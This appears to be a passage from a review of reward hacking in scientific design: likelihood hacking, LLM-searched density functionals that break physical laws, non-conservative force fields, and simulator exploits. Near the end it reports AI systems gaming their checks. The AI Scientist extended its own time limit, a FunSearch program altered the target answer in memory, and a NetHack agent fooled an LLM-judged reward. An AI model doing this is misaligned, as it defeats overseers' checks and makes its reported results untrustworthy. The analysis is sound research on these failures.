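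These runs contained too few exploits to show that the checks suppress hacking under sustained training. The conference abstract states that SafeStan suppresses it, but the latest version states only that the checkers rejected every exploit family found so far. An audit of selected coin-flip runs was more encouraging, finding 11 unnormalised programs among 961 from runs without checks and none among 638 from runs with them.

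### The cost of the rules

To find out how much ordinary modelling the rules exclude, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 existing Stan models and had a language model try to rewrite each one for SafeStan. They ran the originals and the rewritten versions to confirm that the results matched. Of these models, 315 needed no change and 406 needed a minor one, so 62 percent were compatible. The share ranged from 49 to 88 percent depending on the source.

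The remaining 442 models would have needed larger changes. The obstacle in 164 of them was a prior that spreads its probability evenly over an unlimited range. Such a prior has no finite total, so the model has no proper evidence anyway, and the modeller can substitute a very wide normal distribution. Another 40 needed only an instruction for mixtures, which Stan lacks and SafeStan could safely add. These two changes would raise the compatible share to 79.5 percent. The largest remaining group, 109 models, uses hand-written code for unusual likelihoods, for example for data with cut-off values or for animals that observers may have missed.

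The ban on scoring instructions also affects people who want to add physical constraints to a model. A modeller might use Potential to subtract 1,000 nats whenever a concentration is negative, and SafePyMC would reject that program along with the exploits. The modeller would have to write the limit into the prior instead.

### Normalised but impossible

The theorem applies to the exact mathematical value of the evidence, which a computer's calculation may not match. Karwowski and colleagues note that the theorem does not prevent numerical overflow. They also expect new exploits where the evidence is too hard to calculate accurately, because a program could then raise its score by making the approximation fail.

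Normalisation does not limit the score at a single data point either. The model with two thermometers, one of them almost noiseless, is normalised and the safe language would accept it, but its density at the reading of 22 degrees can be made arbitrarily high. Held-out data do expose this fault, because a spike at one reading does not help to predict the next.

Normalisation requires a program to divide a total probability of 1 among the possible datasets. It does not restrict the unknown quantities that the program uses to explain them, which is its most important gap for physical constraints. The chemist's three negative readings illustrate this gap.

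| Model of the concentration | Allows negative values | Total, M | Log evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | Yes | 1 | −5.66 |
| Normal prior plus a 10-nat bonus | Yes | 22,026 | 4.34 |
| Prior cut off at zero, remainder doubled | No | 1 | −8.14 |
| Prior cut off at zero, remainder not doubled | No | 0.5 | −8.83 |

The first model is normalised, although it puts nearly all of its posterior probability on impossible concentrations. The last model allows only possible concentrations, but it counts as likelihood hacking because its prior totals one half instead of one. This happens when a chemist cuts off half the prior and forgets to double the rest. The mistake lowers the score by 0.69 nats.

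A language model could easily write the physical limit in the safe language, for example with a log-normal prior. But the reward would still favour leaving the limit out, as it did for the chemist, because a normalised score can reward only predicting the readings.

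## Accuracy scores that leave out exact physical laws

Scientists often compare formulas for a physical quantity by their average error against reference data. A formula can score well on this measure and still break an exact physical law, because the law applies to every situation and the score covers only those in the data. Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in quantum chemistry in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*. Their team at ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, had language models search for more accurate formulas, both without physical constraints and with penalties for breaking them.

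### What the search could change

A molecule's energy depends on how its electrons move around each other, and calculating it exactly takes too long for all but the smallest molecules. Density functional theory instead calculates the energy from the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. A density functional is a rule that turns the density across the whole molecule into one number, the energy. One part of the exact rule, the exchange-correlation energy, is unknown. It accounts for how electrons avoid each other. Exchange comes from a quantum rule that keeps electrons of the same spin apart, and correlation covers the rest. Chemists have proposed more than 200 approximations to the exchange-correlation energy.

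Many approximations start from a formula for a uniform gas of electrons and multiply it by a correction factor wherever the density is uneven. Duston and colleagues started from ωB97M-V, an accurate functional designed by people, and let the search rewrite three of its factors: one for exchange, one for correlation between electrons of the same spin, and one for correlation between electrons of opposite spin. In ωB97M-V the exchange factor is

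g = 0.85 + c₁w + c₂u,

where w and u measure how far the local kinetic energy and density gradient differ from those of a uniform gas, and c₁ and c₂ are fitted numbers. The factor starts at 0.85 because a separate calculation supplies the other 15 percent of the short-range exchange. The search could not alter that part.

In each of about 400 rounds, a language model planned a change to a formula, wrote it as code and then recorded why it had worked or failed. The benchmark was MGCDB84, a collection of about 5,000 reference energy differences, such as the energy that a reaction releases. An optimiser fitted each new formula's parameters to a training set, and the formula's error on a validation set determined its score. A test set stayed out of the search. The error on each set is a weighted root-mean-square deviation,

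√[(1/N) Σ aᵢ(ΔEᵢ − ΔEᵢ,ref)²],

where N is the number of reactions, ΔEᵢ and ΔEᵢ,ref are the predicted and reference energies of reaction i, and aᵢ is its weight. The weights stop reactions with large energies from swamping the weak attractions between molecules. A weighted error of 4 kcal/mol (kilocalories per mole) therefore doesn't mean that a typical prediction is wrong by 4 kcal/mol.

### How the best unconstrained functional broke the laws

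In the search without constraints, the score depended only on the validation error. The best functional from that search, SAFS26-x, failed all four tests that Duston and colleagues use to screen functionals. In the table, mHa is a thousandth of a hartree, about 0.63 kcal/mol.

| Test | Deviation | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping spin labels | 3.5 mHa | 0.01 mHa |
| Exchange in a uniform gas | 1.67% | 0.5% |
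| Scaling all coordinates | 12.2 mHa | 0.1 mHa |
| Changing the integration grid | 0.100 kcal/mol | 0.015 kcal/mol |

Every electron has a spin, which physicists label up or down. Without a magnetic field, nothing distinguishes the two directions, so swapping the labels must leave the energy unchanged. SAFS26-x breaks this symmetry with a single line of code, which adjusts the factor for opposite-spin correlation:

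`g_ab = g_ab + alpha_cos * zeta`

Here zeta is the spin-up density minus the spin-down density, divided by their sum. The optimiser set alpha_cos to −0.174. At a point where three quarters of the density is spin-up, zeta is 0.5 and the line lowers the factor by 0.087. Swapping the spin labels makes zeta −0.5, and the line then raises the factor by 0.087, so the energy changes even though the molecule is the same. SAFS26-b, a functional from a constrained search, has a similar term that uses the absolute value of zeta, which is 0.5 under either labelling, so the symmetry holds.

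Duston and colleagues explain that the optimiser kept the line because it reduced the training error for molecules with unpaired electrons, such as oxygen. This was probably possible because quantum chemistry programs, by convention, usually count unpaired electrons as spin-up. Zeta would therefore be mostly positive in the benchmark and behave much like its absolute value. If the training set had also included a copy of each molecule with the spin labels swapped, the line would have lowered the factor in one copy and raised it in the other, so keeping it would have done little to reduce the error.

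The uniform-gas test checks a case that physicists can calculate exactly. Both w and u are zero in a uniform gas, so the exchange factor of ωB97M-V is 0.85 whatever values the optimiser assigns to c₁ and c₂. SAFS26-x adds a small neural network made of sigmoids, S-shaped functions whose output is never exactly zero, so the network shifts the factor even in a uniform gas.

Coordinate scaling shrinks or stretches every distance in a molecule by the same proportion, and the density changes to match. The exchange energy must then change in a known proportion, which requires the correction factor to stay the same, but in SAFS26-x it changes. One input to the SAFS26-x network is the Laplacian of the density, a measure of curvature, divided by a power of the density. Duston and colleagues blame the Laplacian for scaling differently from this divisor, but that looks wrong, because halving every distance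 multiplies both by 32 and leaves their ratio unchanged. A likelier cause is a programming error. The code estimates the Laplacian from differences between neighbouring grid points, apparently without dividing by the distances between them.

The same estimate makes the functional sensitive to the integration grid, the set of points at which a computer adds up the energy. A steep switch in the formula for same-spin correlation made the sensitivity worse. No physical law limits how fine a grid a correct functional may need, so this is a numerical fault and not a broken law. But a chemist who changed the grid would get a different answer.

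### Did breaking the laws lower the error?

Duston and colleagues conclude that, without enforced constraints, "benchmark exploitation consistently dominates over physically meaningful innovation". Their numbers give this only limited support. The table shows weighted errors in kcal/mol. GAS22 is a functional from 2022 that an evolutionary search found without a language model. The total combines the validation and test sets but leaves out a group of noble-gas pairs, so SAFS26-b can have a higher total than SAFS26-x despite lower errors on both sets.

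| Functional | Violations penalised | Total | Test | Validation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | – | 4.07 | 3.64 | 4.02 | 3.32 |
| GAS22 | – | 3.77 | 3.19 | 3.74 | 3.27 |
| SAFS26-x | None | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.95 | 2.91 |
| SAFS26-a | Three physical laws | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.65 | 2.76 |
| SAFS26-b | Three laws and the grid | 3.83 | 3.44 | 3.78 | 2.75 |

SAFS26-a has a lower error than SAFS26-x on every set, including the training set, so breaking the laws was not necessary for a high score. Removing constraints never lowers the best attainable score, so the unconstrained search, which did worse, must have missed the best formula available to it. The comparison therefore cannot show how much enforcing the laws reduces the best attainable accuracy.

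The comparison also uses very few runs, apparently one for each combination of language model and constraints. The choice of model affected the error more than the constraints did. With the three laws penalised, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 reached a total error of 3.70 and GPT 5.4 reached 3.90, a difference nearly twice the gap between SAFS26-x and SAFS26-a.

SAFS26-x is unphysical, but it was more accurate than ωB97M-V on the test set, scoring 3.49 against 3.64 (lower is better). Its accuracy therefore did not come only from exploiting quirks of its training data.

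Duston and colleagues also report that every top-scoring functional in one unconstrained search failed at least three of the four tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems because an evolutionary search builds its candidates from earlier ones. One early mistake, such as the faulty Laplacian, can appear in all the later top-scoring functionals and cause two failures in each. A better test would change only the term that breaks a law, refit the other parameters and compare the errors. For the spin term, that would mean replacing zeta with its absolute value.

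In *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026) report a comparison of this kind for a different law. They gave agents based on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the same task, with the same four tests and the same form of penalty. Their main result, the functional O159, passes all four tests. But the uniform-gas test checks only exchange, and O159 wrongly gives a uniform gas no correlation between electrons of the same spin.

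The agents had imposed the correct value on two related functionals and refitted them. The validation errors rose by 0.29 and 0.58 kcal/mol, while repeated fits of one formula differed by at most 0.09. The functional with the larger rise also had a higher training error, up from 3.23 to 3.93. Enforcing this law therefore increases the error, at least for formulas of this type, and omitting it lowered the validation error by more than twice the 0.13 that O159 gained over GAS22. A differently built formula might satisfy the law with a smaller increase in error.

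GAS22 fails the uniform-gas exchange test, with a factor of 0.862 instead of 0.85, yet it has the lowest test error in the table. In Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani's calculations, it also had a lower test error than O159 (3.59 against 3.81). The order reversed on 36 datasets from a newer and more varied collection, where GAS22 had an average normalised error of 1.190 and O159 had 1.139. This reversal is weak evidence that breaking the law makes a functional less accurate on unfamiliar chemistry, because the two functionals differ in many other ways and the confidence interval for the difference in error includes zero.

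Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani also ran an evolutionary search without a language model or a penalty, starting from GAS22. Nine of the ten best new formulas failed the uniform-gas test. These nine fitted the training data better than the one that passed, with errors of 3.19 to 3.27 against 3.44, but they did worse on the validation set. That would be expected if breaking the law helped a formula overfit. However, GAS22 had already failed the test, so the nine may have inherited the fault.

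### The price of a violation

In the constrained searches, Duston and colleagues multiplied a candidate's score by 0.9 for every test it failed. The score is

R = (3.45 / validation error) × 0.9ⁿ,

where n is the number of failures and 3.45 kcal/mol is an arbitrary target. One failure raises the score only if it cuts the validation error by more than 10 percent. Two failures have to cut it by more than 19 percent, and four by more than 34 percent.

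The penalty changed which formula ranked higher during the search. In round 8, adding a new term to all three factors reduced the validation error from 4.40 to 4.34 but broke the uniform-gas limit, so the formula scored 0.9 × 3.45/4.34 = 0.715. In round 80, the language model removed the term from the exchange factor and kept it in the two correlation factors. The error rose to 4.54, but the new formula passed every test and scored 0.760. It became an ancestor of SAFS26-b.

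A 10 percent penalty was large in this search because ωB97M-V was already so accurate. SAFS26-a, the most accurate functional that Duston and colleagues found, has a validation error 9 percent below the published baseline. A single violation would have had to reduce the error by more than that to offset the penalty. The same penalty would do little to deter a violation if the starting point were poor and one change could halve the error.

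The penalty does not depend on the size of a violation. An exchange factor that misses the uniform-gas limit by 0.6 percent receives the same penalty as one that misses by 60 percent, so reducing a violation does not improve the score unless the result falls within the tolerance. Deviations within the tolerance are not penalized. SAFS26-b contains a term that shifts the uniform-gas limit slightly, but the fitted coefficient is small enough for the functional to pass, so it can pass all four tests while obeying the laws only approximately.

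With this penalty, 396 of the 397 formulas submitted by Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani's Opus agents passed every test. The penalty may not be the only reason, because the agents also had instructions to check for each kind of violation.

In *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026) penalised violations much more heavily. They minimised an objective that equals −1 for r2SCAN, their starting functional. A candidate that broke any constraint scored at least 2,000, so no realistic gain could make up for it. The objective rewarded a mathematical property associated with better band-gap predictions, and it contained no data on molecules or solids. A solid's band gap determines whether it conducts electricity.

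The resulting functional reduced the average error for the band gaps of 24 solids from 1.26 to 0.96 electronvolts. It also reduced the average error for 329 chemical reactions from 4.79 to 4.42 kcal/mol, although the search had not fitted any reactions. Strict constraints therefore left room for improvement, though the functional became less accurate at predicting the spacing between atoms in solids.

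### Overfitting with every constraint enforced

The constraints did not prevent the search from overfitting. With all four penalties applied, GPT 5.4 found a functional with a validation error of 3.65, as low as SAFS26-a's. Its test error was 3.96, worse than the original ωB97M-V's 3.64. When Duston and colleagues extended a search with all four penalties from 400 to 800 rounds, the validation error fell a little further, but the test error rose substantially.

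The search used the validation set to choose among hundreds of formulas, so each choice passed a little information about that set into the search, even though the optimiser never fitted parameters to it. The most extreme case came from a run in which Duston and colleagues removed most of the features that kept the candidates varied. The language model copied 61 parameters from an earlier functional, froze them and added four new ones. The resulting functional had the lowest validation error of any candidate, 3.64, and a test error of 4.09.

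Duston and colleagues' headline result is that SAFS26-a improves on ωB97M-V by about 9 percent, but the total error behind this figure includes the validation set. On the test set alone, the improvement over ωB97M-V is 6 percent for SAFS26-a and 12 percent for GAS22.

Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani had the same difficulty with newer models. Their O396 had a lower validation error than O159 (3.14 versus 3.33) but a slightly higher test error. The best functional from their GPT-6 Astra agents was 3.6 percent better than a refitted GAS22 on the validation set but 7.4 percent worse on the test set.

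Overfitting and violations of physical laws need different checks. An overfitted formula can obey every physical law and so pass the physical tests, but a test set will usually detect it. A test set would probably miss the faulty spin term, because the test molecules follow the same labelling convention as the training data.

### Forces that do not conserve energy

Quantum calculations are too slow for simulating thousands of atoms over many steps, so chemists train neural networks to imitate them. Such a network, called a machine-learned force field, predicts the forces on the atoms, and the simulation uses these to move the atoms a tiny distance before the network predicts new forces. In nature, the forces are the slope of an energy surface, with the sign reversed:

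force = −(change in energy) / (change in position).

This relation guarantees conservation of energy. If atoms move and then return to their starting positions, the forces do zero net work on them.

A network can satisfy the law of energy conservation by predicting the energy and calculating the forces from its slope. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) estimate that this extra calculation increases computation by a factor of two to three when the network runs and about three when it trains. Several prominent models, including ORB and Equiformer, avoid it by predicting the forces directly. Their designers hope that the network will learn energy conservation from the training data.

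The usual score is the average force error over a set of separate atomic arrangements, so it omits how the forces in one arrangement relate to those in the next. Suppose an atom travels round a loop 3 ångströms long, and the predicted force is always too large by 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per ångström in the direction of travel. The atom gains 3 meV on every lap and 3 electronvolts after 1,000 laps. Another model could have the same average force error but conserve energy. Its errors would push the atom forward on some stretches and back on others, with no net energy gain.

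Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of a network called PET on simulated liquid water. One calculated forces from the energy, and the other predicted them directly. Their force errors were 19.4 and 24.8 meV per ångström, respectively. Direct prediction, which does not enforce energy conservation, was faster but less accurate for this network. The comparison may be a little unfair to direct prediction, because someone could use the saved time to run a larger network.

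Bigi and colleagues measured the violation using a symmetry that every energy surface has. Moving atom A a small distance must change the force on atom B by as much as moving B the same distance changes the force on A. Their measure is zero when the symmetry holds and one when the forces have no energy-conserving part. The direct version of PET scored 0.004 and ORB scored 0.015, so both came close to obeying the law. For pairs of atoms far apart, however, the violation was nearly as large as the change in force itself.

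These small violations ruined simulations of an isolated system, in which the total energy should stay constant. With the energy-conserving version of PET, the temperature of the water fluctuated around its starting value. With the direct version, it climbed by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and with ORB it climbed about ten times faster. ORB was at a disadvantage because its developers had not trained it on this water data. Even at the slower rate, water that starts at room temperature would gain about 700 degrees in 100 picoseconds, which is a short run in this field.

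### Can a thermostat remove the extra heat?

Many simulations include a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the direct version of PET within 0.1 degrees of the target temperature. It also slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation needed more steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancelled the speed advantage of predicting the forces directly.

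A gentler thermostat, which rescales all the speeds together, left diffusion largely intact and kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees. But someone monitoring only that average would have missed opposite errors in the oxygen and hydrogen temperatures. The oxygen atoms were 9.9 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 degrees too cold. With ORB, the oxygen was 70 degrees too cold and the hydrogen 36 degrees too hot.

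More accurate networks should reduce the problem. The true forces conserve energy, so a network with no force error would conserve it too. Bigi and colleagues expect larger datasets and better models to make the effects less severe. In this respect, force error is a safer objective than the score in the beam example, where maximising the score leads directly to a violation. But the error in existing networks is still too large, since even an asymmetry of 0.004 heated the water quickly.

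It is also hard to train a network to conserve energy. A network can learn that forces rotate with a molecule if its training data include rotated copies, but it can't learn energy conservation this way, because conservation depends on how forces change from one position to the next. Bigi and colleagues considered adding their measure of asymmetry to the training objective, but calculating it exactly could take three extra evaluations for every atom in the system, which would be prohibitively slow.

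They recommend combining the two kinds of force instead. A hybrid version of PET can predict forces directly or calculate them from the energy, with errors of 26.7 and 20.2 meV per ångström respectively. The simulation uses the direct forces for most steps and corrects them with the energy-conserving forces every eighth step. If energy-conserving forces take twice as long to calculate, the combined method should take 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 times as long as direct forces alone. In practice it took about 1.2 times as long, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation.

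Predicting forces directly can also shorten training, because it is faster than calculating them from the energy. Bigi and colleagues first trained a network to predict forces directly, then fine-tuned it to calculate them from the energy. The finished network conserved energy and was as accurate as one trained to calculate forces from the energy from the start, but it took much less time to train.

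Other studies that Bigi and colleagues cite found similar problems. Eissler and colleagues (2025) found that the failure to conserve energy gets worse in larger systems. Loew and colleagues (2024) found that models with direct forces are poor at predicting the vibrations of crystals, which depend on how the forces change as atoms move. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that test error is a better guide to performance on such tasks when a model can conserve energy in a simulation.

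## Designs that exploit a physics simulator

The simulated water heated up because the network predicted slightly wrong forces. A simulation can also gain energy when every force is right, because a computer calculates motion in finite time steps and makes a small error at each one. An optimiser can exploit those errors to raise its score if the score comes from the simulator.

A design can break a physical law because the simulator omits the law, as the solar simulator omits gravity, or because it calculates the law inaccurately for certain designs. A missing law needs a new rule, while an inaccurate calculation needs a better method or a limit on the designs the simulator has to handle. Both faults produce high scores, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

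### Energy from a time step

Take a weight on a frictionless spring. Let x be its distance from rest, v its velocity and ω its natural frequency in radians per second, so that the spring accelerates it by −ω²x. Its energy per unit of mass is

E = ½(v² + ω²x²),

which should never change. The simplest way to simulate the motion is the explicit Euler method, which uses the current position and velocity to predict their values a short time h later:

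new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x.

Putting these into the formula for energy gives

new E = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²].

The terms that contain xv cancel, which leaves

new E = (1 + (ωh)²) E.

The factor is greater than 1 at any position and velocity, so the weight gains energy at every step. If ωh = 0.1, the gain is 1 percent a step. After 100 steps, or about 1.6 full swings, the weight has 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original energy.

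Faster motion makes the error much worse. The simulations in the table use a time step of 0.01 seconds and run for ten simulated seconds. The correct answer in every row is 1.

| Frequency, ω (radians per second) | Time for one swing (seconds) | Final energy relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 21,000 |

A programmer who tested only the slowest motion would find an error of 10 percent and might accept it. Halving the time step cuts the last figure to about 150 but doubles the computation. It is better to update v first and use the new v to update x. With ωh = 0.1, the energy then stays within about 5 percent of a fixed value however long the simulation runs. Both methods use the same spring and force, so the extra energy comes entirely from the numerical method.

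*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and designs by copying and mutating the ones that score best. In an early case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Some of those he selected for swimming moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast.

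Water resists motion, so a twitching limb should lose energy. If drag slows the weight on the spring at a rate γ, each Euler step multiplies its energy, on average, by

1 − γh + (ωh)².

The error adds more energy than the drag removes when ω²h is greater than γ. With γ = 0.5 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, that happens above about 7 radians per second. A limb at 5 radians per second loses energy, although more slowly than it should, while a limb at 10 ends the ten seconds with nearly 150 times the energy it started with. This would explain why only fast twitching worked. It may also explain why the twitching parts were small, since a lighter part responds faster to the same force. Lehman and colleagues give no figures for Sims's simulator, and a limb is more complicated than a spring, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

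### Other exploits from simulated evolution

Sims's simulator also mishandled collisions, so creatures that knocked two corners of their bodies together in a certain way shot into the air. Sims warned in his 1994 paper that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures" (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of the field). He has since published a video in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that includes outtakes of the cheating.

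In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, evolution could change the time step because the simulator used longer steps for soft robots with fewer cells, to save computation. Evolution shrank the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, which gave the robots the energy to vibrate across the ground. The researchers had to increase the damping on contact, raise the minimum size and change the rule for the time step.

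In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. The search produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value overflowed to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had carefully vetted. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The model had probably never been used at such short distances, because no real arrangement has atoms that close together.

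Some strange results are physically possible. When Sims selected creatures for their average speed over ground, evolution produced tall, rigid ones that fell over. Real towers can fall the same way, so the fault was in the reward rather than the simulator, as it was in the boat race.

Testing on real hardware prevents designs from breaking physical laws, but it doesn't fix a bad reward. Dharna and colleagues retell how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a physical circuit meant to generate a steady 25-kilohertz signal. Bird and Layzell had left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. The winning circuit was a radio receiver. It amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals looked steady during the two-millisecond test.

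### How the solar search broke the laws

The solar-panel study contains both kinds of fault. Brenner and colleagues first gave Antigravity, a Google coding agent, the 2012 paper on three-dimensional solar structures and asked it to reproduce the results. Antigravity found the original code online and identified several small errors in the optics, which the team corrected. None of this raised the question of how the structures would be supported, because the code did what it was written to do.

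The simulator models one day, 21 June, in Boston. Every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, it calculates the sun's direction, divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. Otherwise, the simulator calculates how much light the cell absorbs at that angle and follows the reflected light for one bounce. The score is the sum of the power over the day.

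A flat panel does badly when the sun is low. At seven in the morning it receives about a third of the light it would receive facing the sun. Upright panels catch this light but cast shadows on their neighbours. The best design from the first search, which scored about four times as much as a flat panel, reduced this shading by floating its panels near the top of the permitted volume.

Antigravity identified the floating panels as a violation and proposed a connectivity test. The test marks the panels that touch the roof, then repeatedly marks any panel that shares a corner with a marked one. It rounds the coordinates so that tiny differences do not separate corners that should meet. If any panel remains unmarked, the design receives a heavy penalty.

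This test is only a rough substitute for gravity. Real solar panels often stand on thin posts, which cast little shadow. The search could place only panels, so the test ruled out every design on posts. The test is also too lenient, because it would pass a heavy panel that hangs from its neighbour by one corner. This probably did little harm in the case with the tightest limit on panel area, where the best design is two walls and a roof, which could clearly stand.

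Once the test was in place, the search got high scores from the ray tracer with slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them. The simulator did not treat these surfaces as solid, so light passed through one panel and reached the next. Many ray tracers ignore anything very close to the start of a ray, so that rounding errors do not make a panel shade itself. This one may have done something similar and so missed a second panel within that distance. If two nearly touching panels both receive full credit, the simulator counts the same sunlight twice. Slivers can also fall between rays, because the simulator traces only one ray from each cell. It had a rule for shadows but applied it at too few points. One functional from the density-functional search had a similar fault, since it was sensitive to the integration grid.

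Brenner and colleagues call the second patch "overlap penalties" but give no formula. They also list a third exploit, in which the search moved panels outside the permitted box to escape shadows. They may have added the rule in their prompt that any panel outside the box scores zero in response to this.

After each search, Antigravity and a human expert looked for designs that broke physical laws, and Antigravity patched the score or the simulator before the search started again. This process depends on someone recognising each exploit, and a gap of a fraction of a millimetre is harder to see in a picture than a floating panel.

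### A ceiling on the solar yield

A calculation suggests that the floating design had more wrong with it than missing supports. A structure cannot collect more light than enters the box around it, which at any moment is the strength of the sunlight multiplied by the area of the box as seen from the sun. The prompt describes a box as tall as it is wide. For that box, Brenner and colleagues' formula for sunlight and their cell efficiency of 12 percent give a maximum of about 2,600 milliwatt-hours over the whole day, or 2.6 times the yield of the flat panel, even if the panels absorb every ray. Unless the first search used a larger box, a score of four times the flat panel was therefore impossible with or without supports, and the simulator must have counted some light twice or counted output from panels outside the box.

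*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) builds a similar ceiling into the reward for some of its tasks, in which language models design instruments that guide neutron beams. Mirrors and guides cannot pack neutrons more densely, in position and direction together, than the source does, which limits the beam's intensity at a detector. A design fails if its simulated intensity exceeds this limit by more than 10 percent.

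The designs that passed Brenner and colleagues' patched tests all fall below the solar ceiling. The last column of the table comes from the calculation above and is approximate.

| Design | Panel area allowed (multiples of the base) | Energy in a day (mW·h) | Compared with flat panel | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 | 39% |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3 | 1,837.8 | 1.82 | 71% |
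| High table | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 | 77% |
| Open cube (designed by people) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 | 87% |
| South-facing cavity | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 | 90% |
| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 | 89% |

(The yields fit a base about 3.5 centimetres wide, although the prompt gives 20 metres. This does not affect the comparisons between designs.)

At equal panel area, the search beat the human design by 2.9 percent. Its structure is open to the south and has a wall down the middle that catches low sunlight from the east and west. The possible gain was limited, since no design in the same box could have beaten the open cube by more than about 15 percent. A leftover flaw in the ray tracer could account for a margin as small as 2.9 percent, and scoring both designs again with finer cells or a different ray tracer would help to show whether it does.

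The high table may be the more useful result, because its roof and its east and west walls use 40 percent less panel area than the open cube and collect 89 percent as much energy.

Brenner and colleagues were surprised that the waffle, with up to 20 times the base area, did no better than the cavity. They attribute this to panels shading one another. A simpler explanation is that the cavity already collects about nine tenths of the available energy, so extra panels mostly take light that other panels would have collected.

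### Does a language model obey a law it knows?

Sims's creatures contained no information about physics, whereas the language model that wrote the solar designs almost certainly had the information that unsupported objects fall, since any large collection of text makes this clear. The prompt that Brenner and colleagues print contains nothing about support, and the model still proposed floating panels.

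Antigravity, which also relies on a language model, flagged the same panels as a violation when its task was to look for violations. The comparison is imperfect because a human expert helped it and the two systems may have used different models. But it suggests that knowledge available for checking a design may not be used in producing it.

Dharna and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their anecdotes, arguing that foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) do not cure reward hacking and can even "supercharge" it. Their physics cases cannot test this claim, because none of the optimisers was a language model. In a hide-and-seek game from OpenAI, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders forced ramps through the walls by pushing the ramps into a corner at a particular angle.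 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom, and it learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The real game has no such loophole, but the network imitated it inaccurately in situations unlike its training data, and the controller steered towards those situations.

The closest case to an engineer forgetting a constraint comes from a real fusion reactor. A team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in place. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again, and the team removed those coils from the network's control. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher, said human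 engineers would have avoided the coils because they knew about the strain, whereas the controller "didn't have this knowledge". If he is right, a controller given that knowledge might have behaved better, but nobody tested this.

The language-model cases in the collection mostly involve software rules. The AI Scientist, a system that writes its own machine-learning papers, had a two-hour limit on each experiment. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. It had just hit the limit, so it is implausible that it lacked information about the constraint. FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, produced programs that returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for ordinary ones. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed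 it so that it was easier to match. Some of these exploits could have begun as accidents that the search kept because they scored well.

The best support for "supercharge" comes from the dungeon game NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgement of what looked like progress to reward an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, but without travelling to the Oracle. It ate a hallucinogenic monster on the first level and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the scoring code counted as success. Agents from earlier methods had not found this loophole, and the researchers speculate that the language model's guidance made the agent explore further. But the language model only shaped the reward and did not choose the actions, so the case shows a better explorer finding more loopholes and provides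 little evidence about whether knowing a rule leads a model to follow it.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent earned the reward by exploiting a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. A second version, which had also trained specifically on the first few minutes of human games, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting items properly. Neither version was a language model, but the result suggests that the right kind of prior training can keep an agent from exploiting a loophole that the reward leaves open, though general training on human play was not enough.

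Like Krakovna's list, the collection gathers surprising stories, so it cannot show how often language models break rules or whether they do so more than other optimisers. Other studies have less dramatic results. For example, *SciDesignBench* (2026), which trained a language model on rewards from scientific simulators, reports no reward hacking and says the model produced chemically valid molecules. It also warns that simulators fitted to data can still be exploited.

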